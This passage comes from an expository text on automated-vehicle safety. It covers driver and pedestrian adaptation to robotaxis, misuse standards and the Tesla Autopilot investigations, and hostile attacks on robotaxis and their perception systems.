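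If the suburban car used sequential chicken to avoid freezing, its makers would deliberately accept some risk of hitting people, and the safety case would have to justify that risk. Soni and Fox point to a milder deterrent, in which the vehicle enters someone's personal space without touching them. Creeping forward may have much of the same effect. At 1 m/s, with a response time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², the suburban car can stop in 37 centimetres, so it can signal that it is about to proceed and still stop for someone who walks out.

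Real robotaxis do not always yield, either. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that in one week the journalist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars failing to stop for him at a marked crossing in San Francisco. One person's experience cannot give a failure rate, but it shows why pedestrians should not rely on the cars to stop.

### Whether drivers change their behaviour

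The largest recent comparison suggests that drivers leave less room when they cut in front of an automated car. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, used Waymo's public recordings to compare cut-ins in front of its own cars with cut-ins in front of human-driven cars nearby:

| | In front of a Waymo car | In front of a human-driven car |
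|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap | 7.6 m | 9.6 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed advantage of the car cutting in | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |

The difference in median gap remained when Alhuraish and colleagues compared only cut-ins at similar speeds. They offer two explanations, which could both be true. Some drivers may exploit a car they expect to give way, while others may simply have noticed that it brakes reliably.

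The table does not show that these cut-ins were more dangerous. The smallest gaps were rarer in front of Waymo cars, and the typical driver cutting in was pulling away, so the gap was growing. Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that Waymo cars leave more space ahead, which may make short cut-ins possible. They recommend allowing for at least two extra metres, but a longer gap might attract more cut-ins.

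*Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of New South Wales experiment that found a change in traffic involving no learning. The experiment put 63 drivers in a simulator and raised the share of automated trucks among newly generated vehicles from 20% to 80%. The share of following time that drivers spent less than 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle in front fell from 28.5% to 18.1%. Drivers kept the same gaps as before behind each type of vehicle, but they left more room behind trucks, and the time they spent behind trucks rose from 8% to 48% of their following time. An analyst who looked only at the average might have concluded that automation had changed how people drive.

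Each drive lasted about eight minutes, and all took place in a single session, so the experiment could not detect habits that take months to form. Other studies did find that drivers adjust to automated vehicles. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) describes a field test in which 18 drivers accepted smaller gaps and kept shorter headways around an automated vehicle. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulator study in which drivers' responses differed significantly depending on whether an automated car yielded, refused to yield or adapted to them. So a software update that makes the suburban car drive more politely could also change how the drivers around it behave, and make earlier traffic data less reliable.

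### Whether pedestrians change theirs

Pedestrians have so far shown more caution than the game of chicken predicts. *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (Pu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses near-collisions recorded in six American cities and suggests that people react faster to automated vehicles than to ordinary ones, cross more slowly in front of them and yield to them more often. Some of this evidence comes from simulated pedestrians trained on the recordings, so it is weaker than direct observation. The automated vehicles also carried conspicuous sensors, which may have made people more cautious.

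In *Pedestrians perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours*, Hulse watched people encounter automated shuttle pods in a shared space. People crossed boldly at first but less boldly over time, and those passing the pods usually gave way. Hulse attributes this to uncertainty and discomfort. In *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior* (2025), pedestrians hesitated in front of left-turning automated vehicles in nine recorded cases, possibly because the vehicles did not visibly slow down. Human drivers often braked earlier, which may have shown pedestrians that they intended to yield.

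This caution may fade as people gain experience. Chang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis*, gave 33 people 20 minutes to cross a road used by commercial robotaxis as many times as they could. Their trust in the vehicles rose, and it was higher among people who reported making more mistakes as pedestrians, such as crossing without checking the traffic. Chang and colleagues suggest that the robotaxis' safe responses to such mistakes reinforced their trust. The analysis didn't cover crossing behaviour, so it doesn't show that anyone took more risks afterwards.

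Trusting one vehicle can also put a pedestrian in danger from another. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises a 2021 virtual-reality experiment in which 60 people generally hesitated in front of automated cars. But when an automated car gave way in the near lane, they accepted shorter gaps in front of ordinary cars in the far lane. On the suburban road, the car could stop correctly for a pedestrian who then walked in front of an oncoming car driven by a human.

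These studies support planning for somewhat closer cut-ins now, but they cannot show whether pedestrians will eventually stop looking, because none followed the same people for months among large numbers of automated cars.

### Predictors that learn from recordings

Many current systems use neural networks that learn from large collections of recorded traffic to forecast movement, and these networks can represent many possible futures at once. The Motion Transformer, which Hu and colleagues used in one test, produced 64 possible paths for an oncoming car at each moment. When that car, controlled by a simulated opponent, suddenly turned left across a junction, a planner that relied on the network's forecasts collided with it. The Deception Game planner used the same network and passed safely, as did a planner that guarded against every action. Hu and colleagues examined only one junction,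 so the result doesn't show how often this failure happens.

The recordings may contain too little dangerous behaviour. Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, compared Waymo's widely used collection with their own helicopter video of robotaxis in Phoenix. The Waymo data contained too few short headways and sudden decelerations. One likely reason is that Waymo uses later frames to smooth each path, which can remove abrupt movements. Waymo has also added no new driving to the collection since 2021. The two datasets come from different years and mostly from different places, so smoothing may not explain the whole gap. The cut-in study by Alhuraish and colleagues used the Waymo collection, so it has the same weakness.

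Even accurate recordings of routine traffic can be a poor guide to how people drive in an emergency. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier simulator study that fitted four car-following models to each driver. When an emergency shocked the drivers, they braked harder than all four models predicted. A car relying on such a forecast would overestimate how much room it had behind the vehicle ahead.

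Average accuracy can hide these failures. If a predictor is wrong by 1 metre in 99,900 recordings and by 10 metres in the 100 where somebody swerves, its average error is 1.009 metres, less than 1% higher than if it predicted swerves as well as ordinary driving. Developers should therefore report errors separately for swerves, sudden braking and people running into the road.

### Using forecasts in a safety case

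A forecast can safely make the car more careful. If the car predicts that a pedestrian is about to cross, it can slow down early, and a mistaken forecast usually delays it by a few seconds, provided the driver behind has time to react. Using a forecast to make the car less careful requires much stronger evidence. Suppose the car would pass close to someone because it estimates their chance of stepping out at 1 in 10,000. To check that estimate, its makers would have to count how often people stepped out in tens of thousands of comparable cases with equally low forecasts. Until they have done so, the car should keep to its fixed behaviour bounds, however low the estimated chance is.

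Simulation can supply more cases only if the simulated people react as real ones do. *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model* (2026) compares the default pedestrian in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a model based on human behaviour. The default pedestrian mostly walked straight ahead and often crossed in traffic gaps as short as six seconds. Tests with it could exaggerate some dangers, because it doesn't adjust to avoid a collision, and could miss others that arise from how people respond.

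*A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) lists ten kinds of crossing behaviour that a simulated pedestrian could reproduce. For example, people sometimes start to cross and then retreat to the kerb, and in heavy traffic they may cross lane by lane instead of waiting for one large gap. Some studies find that people are more willing to step out in front of a faster vehicle than a slower one when both are the same number of seconds away. The faster vehicle needs more room to stop and would hit the pedestrian harder, but a test that varied only the time gap would miss this behaviour.

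## Misuse by the system's own users

Drivers, passengers, remote operators and patients can also make a system dangerous by misusing it, even if they mean no harm. A safety case may assume that a driver watches the road, or that a clinic uses a device only for its stated task, but users may routinely do something else. Analysts therefore try to predict misuse early, while designers can still change what the system allows.

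### Slips, misuse and abuse

Some misuse is accidental. In a slip, someone means to do the right thing but does something else. *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs*, by van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues (2025) for the Dutch research organisation TNO, reviews studies of drivers who misunderstood what their car was doing. (SOTIF is the safety of the intended functionality, covered by ISO 21448, and an HMI is a human-machine interface.) In one study, a researcher drove a Tesla Model S for six months. The lever for cruise control and automatic steering was directly below the turn signal lever, and several times the car sped up when she meant to change lanes.

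ISO's definition of misuse includes such unintended actions but excludes deliberate alterations to the system. ISO adds that overconfidence in a system can lead to misuse. It classifies misuse by its effect. Direct misuse can cause the system itself to behave dangerously, for example when a driver switches on a motorway function in a town and the car doesn't react to a stop sign. Switching a system on outside the ODD given in the user manual counts as direct misuse even if the car could have prevented it.

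Indirect misuse makes the dangerous behaviour harder to control or its results more severe, but does not cause it. A driver who falls asleep while supervising a motorway assistant cannot correct its errors, and a passenger who unbuckles a seat belt will be hurt more badly in a crash.

Indirect misuse leads to harm only in combination with other failures. ISO describes a motorway assistant with a camera that checks whether the driver is paying attention. A crash requires the assistant to steer wrongly while the driver is inattentive and the camera fails to detect the inattention. In an invented example, the assistant steers wrongly once in 1,000 hours, the driver is inattentive 10% of the time, and the camera misses a fifth of that inattention. If the three are independent, they coincide once in 50,000 hours. But a driver who has seen no errors for months may stop watching. If inattention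 rises to 50%, the figure becomes once in 10,000 hours, although neither the assistant nor the camera has got worse.

ISO 21448 does not cover "feature abuse", meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. The TNO report defines abuse differently, as use of a vehicle by a driver who cannot take over the driving if necessary. ISO lists the sleeping driver under indirect misuse, but TNO's wording would make this abuse. A driver who knowingly uses a motorway-only system in town fits ISO's example of direct misuse, and arguably its description of feature abuse.

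The label matters because an analyst may ignore whatever counts as abuse. Van der Ploeg and colleagues exclude abuse because they say it is unpredictable and cannot be measured accurately. Their argument is unconvincing for drunk driving, for instance, since police and hospitals have recorded it for decades.

### Medical devices and the EU AI Act

Medical-device standards define misuse differently. ISO 14971, on risk management, defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the manufacturer did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. Both professionals and patients can commit it, deliberately or accidentally.

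IEC 62366-1, on usability, distinguishes use error from abnormal use. A use error is an action, or a failure to act, that leads to a different result from the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. Use errors include slips, forgotten steps and mistakes caused by misunderstanding the device. Abnormal use is a deliberate violation of normal use that no further reasonable measure in the user interface could control.

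Suppose a patient thinks their automatic insulin pump keeps their blood sugar too high, so they enter a meal they do not plan to eat to get an extra dose. This deliberate false entry could cause dangerously low blood sugar. But the manufacturer cannot dismiss the act as abnormal use if it could reasonably have offered a lower target or made the pump query the entry. By the same test, a car maker could not disregard drivers who use a motorway assistant in town if a simple lock would stop them.

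Manufacturers following IEC 62366-1 identify the tasks in which a use error could cause harm. They watch representative users try out early designs, then test the finished interface. Under ISO 14971, manufacturers should first make the design safer, then add protective measures such as alarms, and rely on instructions and warnings last.

The EU AI Act similarly defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". Article 9 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to estimate and evaluate the risks from both intended use and such misuse. They must reduce these risks through design as far as is technically feasible, so a warning in the manual is not enough if a design change would work.

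Under amendments made in 2026, this duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. Cars remain under vehicle approval law, so Article 9 does not apply to them directly.

### Working through a possible misuse

To predict misuse, an analyst asks who the users are, what tempts them to depart from the intended use, what the system lets them do and what could follow. The analyst then looks for a design change that removes the temptation, or at least the opportunity. Some invented examples for the suburban car are:

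| User | Temptation | What the car allows | Possible result | Design change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger in a queue near their destination | Walking would be quicker | Doors open whenever the car is stationary | The door hits a passing cyclist | A button that asks the car to stop early at a safe place |
| Passenger on a short trip | The seat belt is uncomfortable | The car keeps driving after the passenger unbuckles | Worse injuries in a crash | A more comfortable belt, and a car that pulls over if it is undone |
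| Remote operator with several cars waiting | Quick approvals clear the queue | Approval before the video has loaded | The car pulls out in front of a cyclist | Fewer cars per operator, and no approval without live video |

The first change is better than locking the doors, which frustrates passengers and could trap them in a fire. A passenger who can get out nearby has little reason to open the door in traffic.

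In *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions*, written mostly by car makers and suppliers, Cao, Griffon and colleagues (2021) ask whether developers have described all reasonably foreseeable mistakes and misuse, including intentional misuse. They also ask whether users trust the system too much, and recommend collecting anonymous statistics on misuse once the system is on sale. These statistics matter because trust can grow over months of use, so a trial with first-time users may miss the most common kinds of misuse. Developers can answer "no" to some of the code's questions, though Cao and colleagues strongly recommend recording the reasons.

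Analysts using the TNO method look for misunderstandings in more detail. They diagram every message between the car and its driver as the car changes from one driving mode to another, and ask whether each message could fail to get through, go unnoticed or be misunderstood. They then test the weak points on the road.

When van der Ploeg and colleagues tried this with a BMW 740d, the manual led them to believe that the car would switch to hands-off driving automatically when conditions were right. In fact, the display showed that the mode was ready, and the car switched only when the driver let go of the wheel. Owners without the researchers' expertise could make the same mistake. The method examines changes of mode, so it can miss confusion that arises within a mode, and the researchers did not calculate how often confusion would lead to harm.

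The same questions apply to professionals. Some hospitals use software that examines brain scans for signs of a blocked large artery, which can cause a severe stroke, and alerts a specialist. It is meant to move urgent cases up the queue. The US Food and Drug Administration was concerned that some health care providers were not using the software as intended, and in April 2022 it reminded providers that the software does not replace a doctor's reading of the scan. The software may not check every artery, so a scan that triggers no alert can still show a blockage.

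A doctor with many scans to read may be tempted to take the absence of an alert as reassurance and leave that scan until last. The agency's letter was only a warning. A design change might make the software list the arteries it did not check, or limit how long a scan without an alert can wait.

### Drivers using Autopilot on unsuitable roads

The most detailed public record of this kind of misuse concerns Tesla's Autopilot. Autopilot combines cruise control that adjusts to traffic with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. It is a Level 2 system, meaning it steers and controls the speed but the driver must watch the road throughout. According to its *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*, Tesla designed Autosteer for controlled-access highways, which have no cross traffic, except when it operates with a separate feature for city streets. But drivers could also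 switch it on elsewhere.

In May 2016 a driver using Tesla's Autopilot in Williston, Florida, died when his car hit a lorry crossing the highway. The following year the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but cannot order recalls, recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. In March 2019 another Tesla driver died in a similar crash in Delray Beach, Florida. The board found that Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot in this way had contributed to the crash. Tesla argued that such restrictions do not apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where it is suitable.

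The road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation in August 2021, after Teslas on Autopilot had hit emergency vehicles at crash scenes. By June 2022 it had closely reviewed 191 crashes and set aside 85 because of outside factors or a lack of evidence. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), the main factor in about half of the other 106 appeared to be a driver who did not respond adequately. In about a quarter, it appeared to be the use of Autopilot in conditions where the owner's manual warned of possible limitations, such as cross traffic, rain or ice.

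The car's check on drivers was part of the problem. The check was for hands on the steering wheel, but in 37 of the 43 crashes with detailed data, the driver's hands were on the wheel in the last second. Many of these drivers therefore met the check's requirement without driving safely. NHTSA concluded that driver misuse does not rule out a defect in the car, particularly if the design makes the misuse foreseeable.

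By the end of the investigation, NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes and found 467 that fitted three patterns. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the details. The patterns correspond roughly to ISO's kinds of misuse, although ISO's terms are not NHTSA's own labels:

| Pattern | Likely kind of misuse | Crashes before the recall | Early crashes after the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
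| The front of the car hit something in its path | Mostly indirect: the driver was not watching | 211 | 9 |
| The car lost its grip on a slippery road | Direct: use in unsuitable conditions | 145 | 6 |
| The driver switched off Autosteer without noticing | Slip | 111 | 5 |

The first group included 13 fatal crashes, in which 14 people died. NHTSA could measure how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the frontal crashes. It had been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them. At 110 km/h, a car covers about 150 metres in that time. A driver who took two seconds to react and then braked at 7 m/s² would stop from that speed in under 130 metres.

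Some crashes involved both direct and indirect misuse. In July 2023 a Tesla in Warrenton, Virginia, was travelling at highway speed on a rural road with cross traffic when it hit a lorry turning across its path. The crash was fatal and closely resembled those in Williston and Delray Beach. NHTSA judged that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid it.

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (April 2024) attributed misuse of Autopilot to a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. Autopilot took more control than other makers' Level 2 systems and monitored drivers less effectively. If drivers tried to adjust the steering themselves, Autosteer resisted and then switched off, which could discourage them from staying involved in the driving. The name "Autopilot" may also have encouraged drivers to trust the system too much.

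### The 2023 recall and what followed

Tesla filed a recall of about two million cars on 12 December 2023. The remedy was a software update that enlarged some warnings, checked drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on, and suspended their use of Autopilot for a week if they repeatedly ignored warnings. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) records that almost 99% of the cars had received the update by January 2026.

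Drivers could still use Autopilot off the highway. Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* reports that Tesla responded by increasing warnings on roads with intersections and enforcing driver attention more strictly as the car approached traffic controls.

NHTSA soon doubted that this was enough and opened a new inquiry on the day the first one closed, citing preliminary tests and crashes of updated cars (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). Its letter the next month, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), lists 20 such crashes, which between them showed all three of the earlier patterns. When testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference between the old and new software in the timing of warnings. One remedy for accidental deactivation was a setting that lets drivers start Autopilot with a single pull of the lever and cancels both steering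 and cruise control when they override the steering. This setting was off by default on cars already sold, and drivers could change it even while driving.

The 20 crashes show that the update did not prevent every crash of these kinds, but it may still have reduced their number. The mix of the three patterns was almost the same as before, as would be expected if the update had no effect or if it reduced all three equally. To tell which happened, analysts need to know how far people drove with and without the update. NHTSA asked Tesla for those figures, but its *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024) shows that the agency withheld Tesla's entire first reply at the company's request.

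Crash counts also have gaps. For the most part, Tesla's cars automatically reported only crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags inflate in only 18% of the crashes that American police record. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit because Tesla had reported many crashes months after they happened, although most reports were due within five days of the company learning of the crash (NHTSA, 2025). Tesla blamed a data collection problem, which it said it had fixed.

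By 2026 the federal inquiries also covered Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more capable Tesla system that still requires supervision. In March, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) moved an inquiry covering about 2.4 million cars to a more advanced stage, after identifying nine incidents, one of them fatal. In the crashes reviewed, FSD did not detect that glare or something in the air was impairing its cameras, or did not warn the driver until just before impact. Tesla estimated that a later update might have affected three of the nine incidents. NHTSA (2026) planned to examine six more recent incidents. The drivers may have done nothing wrong in entering poor conditions, but the system still relied on them to notice the danger.

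The agency closed a separate inquiry into a feature for moving the car remotely because incidents were rare and minor, according to *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (Insurance Journal, 2026). In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described further deaths, based on federal records, but redactions in those records limit what the public can learn.

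### Warning the driver or refusing to run

Tesla bases its case for warnings on the driver's responsibility. A driver using a Level 2 system is still operating the car and can see things the software cannot detect, such as a flooded road or a highway exit missing from the map. If the system were disabled whenever it was uncertain, it would also be unavailable on many roads where an attentive driver could use it safely.

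A system that refuses to switch on in unsuitable conditions can create a danger of its own, because drivers may take its availability as proof that conditions are suitable. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm (2026) analyse a hands-off system that wrongly classifies conditions as inside its ODD. It switches on, and the driver lets go of the wheel while the car still needs steering. The researchers recommend strict conditions for switching the system on, and cross-checks between different kinds of sensors.

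Other cars already block some automated modes when conditions are unsuitable. The BMW in the TNO tests offered its most automated mode only on approved motorway sections, in a queue of traffic, below 60 km/h and on a dry road. Its hands-off mode required a road similar to a motorway, and a camera had to confirm that the driver was looking at the traffic. But the manual's operating requirements for the basic hands-on steering assistant did not include a type of road. BMW therefore restricted the modes in which the driver does less, and relied more on the driver when the basic assistant was in use.

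There is a strong case for preventing Autopilot from running on types of road it wasn't designed for. Drivers kept using it where the manual advised against it, and several died in crashes with crossing lorries. Tesla's cars appear able to detect the type of road, because the recall update applies extra checks when a driver uses Autosteer away from controlled-access highways. The software could use the same information to keep the system off. If the system is already running when the car reaches the end of a highway, it would need to hand over control safely instead of simply switching off.

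Weather is harder, because rain and glare worsen gradually and can impair the sensors meant to detect them. A system may have to slow down and warn the driver early, and refuse to start only when conditions are clearly bad.

Refusal would also leave much of the Autopilot problem unsolved. All 16 crashes at emergency and roadworks scenes that NHTSA examined in 2022 happened on controlled-access highways, where Tesla intended drivers to use the system. To prevent crashes like these, the car has to check that the driver is watching the road, and detecting hands on the wheel is not enough to establish that.

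## Deliberately hostile behaviour

A hostile person may want a car to stop, break down or crash, whereas someone who misuses a car usually still wants to arrive safely. Traffic records are a poor guide to when or how a hostile person will try to cause such an event.

### Why past frequencies mislead

Police in Denver believe that one man threw eggs at Waymo robotaxis about 30 times after the service opened there in September 2026, according to Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*. If 30 unconnected people had thrown the eggs, an analyst could expect roughly 15 to 45 eggings in the next period of the same length. With one man responsible, the number could drop to zero if he loses interest, or rise sharply if others copy him. In a similar case, one man was charged with slashing tyres on 17 cars, according to the OECD's *Waymo Slasher Charged with 17 Counts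 of Robotaxi Vandalism* (2024).

Attackers can also seek out weaknesses that ordinary traffic rarely exposes. Suppose the suburban car overlooks a pedestrian only in a combination of light, clothing and posture that occurs by chance once in 10 million encounters. A fleet with 100,000 encounters a day would meet it about once in 100 days. Someone who finds the combination can recreate it every evening and tell others how. If the makers fix the fault, that person can look for another, so even an accurate count of incidents goes out of date once the makers act on it.

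Incident counts still help predict crude, unplanned harassment. A company can use them to estimate how many support staff it needs on a Saturday night, for example. The counts are much less useful for estimating the chance of a planned attack.

### Rating effort instead of probability

The threat analysis in ISO/SAE 21434, the vehicle cybersecurity standard, rates how much effort an attack would take. The software company itemis explains that a motivated attacker will carry out an attack step as soon as they have the resources for it, so a low-effort attack counts as highly feasible even if nobody has tried it yet.

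The analyst first lists the assets (the things worth protecting) and describes how someone could damage them and what harm would follow. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) links the standard's steps to two existing catalogues so that this work depends less on the analyst's imagination. STRIDE sorts threats into types such as impersonation and tampering, and CAPEC describes known patterns of attack.

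Next, the analyst rates the harm from negligible to severe. Synopsys, another software company, explains that the rating covers harm to road users in terms of safety, money, the vehicle's operation and privacy, but not the cost to the manufacturer's business.

The analyst rates the feasibility of an attack using five factors. UL, a product-testing and standards organisation, lists these as time, expertise, knowledge of the product, equipment and window of opportunity. The rating has four levels. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) defines them by effort, from "high" for an attack that takes little effort to "very low" for one that takes a great deal.

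None of the five factors measures motive. An easy attack gets the same rating whether it appeals to thousands of people or to nobody, so the analyst has to ask who would want to carry out each attack when drawing up the list of threats.

UL multiplies impact by feasibility to get a risk value. According to Kayashima, Kawaguchi and colleagues, the company then sets a cybersecurity goal if it decides to reduce the risk, or records a claim if it decides to keep or share it. They also note that the standard sets requirements for these ratings without naming specific methods, so two competent teams could rate the same attack differently.

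### From a motive to a countermeasure

The standard deals with attacks on a vehicle's electronics, but the same reasoning works for an attack in the street. Here is an invented entry for the suburban car, with impact and feasibility each scored from 1 to 4:

| Part of the analysis | Entry |
|---|---|
| People and motive | Two people want to rob a passenger |
| Means and access | At a red light, one stands against the front bumper and the other tries the doors |
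| Feasibility | High (4): it takes seconds and needs no skill, equipment or inside knowledge |
| Harm and impact | The robbers injure the passenger: severe (4) |
| Risk value | 4 × 4 = 16, the highest possible |
| Hazardous scenario | The car is waiting at a light with one person in front and another at a door, and it stays where it is |
| Countermeasure | Keep the doors locked, alert a remote operator and back away if the road behind is clear |
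| Risk value afterwards | 3 × 4 = 12, because the robbers now also have to block the road behind |

The threat analysis and the safety analysis are linked through the hazardous scenario. A decision table for ordinary traffic would mark staying put as the safe option when somebody is standing in front of the car. The threat analysis adds a case in which staying put leads to harm. The safety engineers then have to check the countermeasure, because a car that suddenly reverses at a red light could hit a cyclist waiting behind it.

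The scores of 16 and 12 only rank risks and are not probabilities, so the makers cannot add them to an estimate of collisions per million kilometres. The safety case needs a separate argument that the makers have made hostile acts harder to carry out or less harmful.

That argument has to cover more than collisions. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), commissioned by the British Department for Transport, lists assault on board among the hazards that can harm passengers directly.

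### Blocked, vandalised and burned cars

*Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians* (2018), a research survey, warned that people might behave maliciously towards cars travelling without passengers, as they had towards robots in shopping malls. Protesters in San Francisco later found they could disable a robotaxi by putting traffic cones on its bonnet, according to Popular Science's *A crowd torched a Waymo robotaxi in San Francisco*.

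Other attacks destroyed cars. *Videos show San Francisco crowd destroying Waymo robotaxi* (Mollman, 2024) describes how a crowd celebrating the Lunar New Year in San Francisco's Chinatown in February 2024 surrounded a Waymo, broke its windows and set off fireworks inside it. People burned several more Waymos during protests over immigration raids in Los Angeles in June 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that it was unclear whether they had singled out the Waymos or the cars happened to be there. Keeping cars away from large protests would help in either case.

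Attacks on occupied cars are more worrying for a safety case. The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026), KQED and Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, describe four in which people used the car's caution to hold it in place:

| When and where | What people did | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, San Francisco | Two men stood in front of the car and demanded the passenger's phone number | A few minutes |
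| May 2025, Los Angeles | Five men on e-bikes surrounded the car and banged on the windows | About 5 minutes |
| January 2026, San Francisco | A man punched the windows and threatened to kill the three passengers | About 6 minutes |
| May 2026, San Francisco | Two men smashed the windows around a passenger | About 10 minutes |

In a May 2026 attack, vandals smashed a Waymo robotaxi with a passenger inside. The car stayed still after one man grabbed its bumper. The passenger, Sherman Watson, reported a possible cut from the glass and sought therapy, according to the AI Incident Database's *Waymo Robotaxi Reportedly Remained Immobilized While Vandals Smashed Vehicle with Passenger Inside* (2026).

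These cases show that trapping a passenger is easy, but we can't tell from them how often it happens, because incidents that nobody films or reports don't become public. Waymo called such situations "exceedingly rare" in 2024, when it was providing about 100,000 rides a week. Even at a rate of one ride in a million, Waymo's 15 million trips in 2025 would have included about 15 such incidents.

The motives varied. The attacker in January 2026 was angry that the passengers were giving money to a robot, while the men in 2024 were interested in the passenger and might have harassed her anywhere. Some hostility may come from fear. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)*, a 2023 analysis of public comments, quotes opponents who described near misses and cars creeping towards people on crossings. The comments suggest that driving more considerately around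 pedestrians might remove one source of resentment, although they don't show that any of these opponents would attack a car.

Researchers have learned little about deliberately hostile behaviour from experiments so far. In Soni and Fox's study, even the participants who deliberately tested the safety operator knew that someone would stop the vehicle.

People can also use the car to commit a crime. *A thief used a Waymo as a getaway car* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that a burglar left a San Francisco yoga studio in a Waymo in January 2026, and that police still had no suspect about six months later. Waymo disabled another robotaxi and called the police after two 15-year-olds allegedly fired toy guns from it. *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (Neuman, 2026) covers the objections to this response. Remote shutdown can protect people outside the car, but the company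 must know what its passengers are doing, and a mistaken shutdown could strand someone in danger.

### A car that always yields

The passengers in the January attack called Waymo's support line. Staff said they would not direct the car away while someone was standing nearby, and that the passengers would be fine with the doors locked. A taxi driver could have driven off. The Waymo left only after bystanders distracted the attacker and he moved far enough away.

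Waymo has good reasons to be cautious. An operator watching through cameras might miss a person beside a wheel, or mistake someone asking for help for an attacker. If passengers could order the car forward, a hostile passenger could use it as a weapon. A car that sometimes drove at people would endanger many more pedestrians than attackers.

A car that could recognise hostility might make an exception only when it was justified. *Responses to vulnerable road user's adversarial behavior* (Khamis, Tong and Burns, 2024), a patent document for General Motors, describes software that rates the risk of hostile behaviour from a pedestrian as none, low or high. The software bases this rating on gestures, sounds, who has right of way and how long the person takes to cross, and the car responds accordingly.

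Because hostile people are rare, even accurate software could flag mostly innocent people. Suppose 10 million people stand close in front of the suburban car's fleet over some period, and 100 of them are hostile. Software that recognises 95% of hostile people and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others would flag 95 hostile people and about 10,000 innocent ones. Fewer than one in 100 of the people it flagged would be hostile. Some of the others might be flagged because they walk slowly, since a long crossing time is one of the patent's signs of hostility.

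A warning this unreliable can justify locking the doors or connecting a remote operator, because those steps rarely hurt anyone if the warning is false, but it cannot justify driving at a person.

Backing away is a better option when the sensors show a clear path, though attackers can respond by blocking both ends of the car. Passengers could also have more control over functions that don't move the car. Watson could not sound the horn during the ten-minute attack, and doing so might have attracted help.

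The passenger the two men harassed in 2024 suggested keeping cars out of certain areas. That would probably prevent some incidents, but would also deny the service to people who live there.

Passengers disagree about how much the current policy matters. Doug Fulop, one of those trapped in January, said he would avoid Waymo at night unless the policy changed. The passenger surrounded by e-bikes felt safe behind the locked doors and thought a human driver might have panicked or made matters worse. The woman harassed in 2024 still considered Waymo safer than a ride-hailing service, where some drivers had made her uncomfortable. A comparison of overall passenger safety would have to include assaults by drivers, which a driverless car prevents.

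### Fooling perception and prediction

Cones and covered sensors blind a car. Deceiving it about its surroundings is potentially more dangerous, because it may keep driving normally.

There is some evidence that deception can work on commercial products. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee reported that a small alteration to a speed limit sign made the cameras in two 2016 Teslas read 35 mph as 85, and that the cars began to speed up. The same alteration did not work on a newer version of the camera, so a result on one product may not apply to its successor.

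An attack's success rate on single images is also a poor guide to its success on the road. Suppose a car's camera system misreads an altered stop sign in 90% of images. A car approaching at 50 km/h from 60 metres away, taking ten images a second, would capture the sign about 43 times. If the errors were independent, the system would misread every image in only about 1% of approaches. But successive images look much alike, so the errors would tend to occur together and the true figure could be far higher. A map that records the sign would give the car another way to detect it.

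A driver can attack another car's prediction software by altering their path slightly so that the software forecasts their movements wrongly. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (Hagenus, 2024) points out that earlier tests changed only the part of the path that the software had already observed. The driver's later movements could then become unrealistic, which made it hard to tell whether the software was weak or the test was unfair.

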